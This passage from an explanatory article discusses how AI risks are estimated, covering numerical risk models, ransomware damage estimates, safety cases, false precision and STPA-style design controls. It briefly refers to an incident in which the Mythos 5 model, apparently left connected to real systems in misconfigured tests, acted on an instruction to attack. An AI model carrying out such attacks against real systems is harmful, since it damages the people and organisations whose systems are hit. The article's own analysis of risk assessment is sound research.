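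AI models change quickly, for better or worse. Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the re-created incident, but the results for one version could not be used to judge the other. Each new version needs new tests, and so does any change in the tools it can use. The risk estimates also go out of date. Attackers, unlike a booster joint, respond to the defenses against them. Jackson and colleagues point out that because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, a model of one typical attack may not even cover the following year.

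No agreed list of AI hazards exists either. An aircraft manufacturer can start from known functions, such as steering and braking, and ask what happens if each one fails. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists a large number of risks that researchers have proposed or observed, and many of its entries overlap. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where they think analysts can clearly specify how a system might fail. This overstates the difference a little, because analysts in those industries missed the way the 787's battery burned and what operators would do at Chernobyl, but the difference is still large.

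### The arguments about using numbers

Murray and colleagues argue for numerical estimates in their paper on the method. Numbers let people compare an AI risk with better-known risks, and they let regulators set a limit on harm, as aviation regulators do. They also make a prediction easier to disprove. If analysts expect AI to increase damage tenfold and the damage hardly changes, something was clearly wrong, whereas a prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" could be consistent with almost any outcome.

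Published numbers also make it easier to hold their authors to account. SaferAI's team printed each input and its source, so an outsider can find that the ransomware model implies 13 successful attacks per group, while the team's own reading of the records suggests 35. Nobody could have found this discrepancy if the report had only called the risk "moderate".

Murray and colleagues hope for statements such as 90% confidence that the expected yearly damage from an AI model will exceed $1 billion. Their ransomware estimate runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, which is too wide to show whether the risk is above or below that limit. A regulator could use the estimate to see which inputs most need better data, but not to decide whether to approve or ban an AI model.

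Combining probabilities is also a problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers have tried to attach a probability to each claim in the argument. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true, and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 90% certain. Making it much more certain would require confidence in each claim that AI researchers can rarely justify.

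Critics of numerical estimates worry most about false precision. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that adding detail to a risk model is worthwhile when the data are poor, because the detail can give "a false sense of accuracy" and make the result more sensitive to guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Readers given a single score may stop asking about harms that are hard to measure, such as discrimination, or that have no relevant history, such as loss of human control over AI.

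Nobody can yet check the most important estimates against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and the estimates are meant to help prevent them. Years without a catastrophe set only a loose upper limit on its rate; ten years without a certain kind of biological attack, for example, would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year. Even for ordinary cybercrime, comparing attacks with and without AI is becoming harder, because criminals increasingly use AI and will soon carry out few attacks without it.

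Workshop participants also thought that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that a system is safe, which is what a developer usually wants to demonstrate.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several different risk models and comparing them. Two models may disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be enough to make a decision. This is sensible if the models really are different. AI risk models that rely on the same benchmarks, or use the same language model as an expert, could agree because they share omissions, like the Ispra teams that shared a fault tree.

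Leveson's objection that failure records describe past systems applies especially strongly here. Murray and colleagues cite her work in their cybersecurity paper to support the point that older industries improved their safety over decades by learning from failures. They do not address her case against estimating likelihoods, although their own method depends on such estimates.

Her alternative would have suited the misconfigured tests well. An engineer following STPA would ask what could happen if an AI model received an instruction to attack while connected to real systems, without first estimating how often that might occur. The best control would be to remove the connection by design. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, a conclusion that required no failure rate.

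Misuse by criminals is harder to prevent by design, because the same abilities help the people who defend computer systems. Deciding whether the benefits of releasing an AI model outweigh the added harm requires at least a rough estimate of that harm. Jackson and colleagues describe another SaferAI paper, which proposes that developers would have to guarantee that certain unacceptable events cannot occur, and would use probabilities for the remaining risks. Nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee for a large language model's behaviour, but developers can offer firmer assurances about what surrounds the model, such as whether a test machine is connected to the internet.
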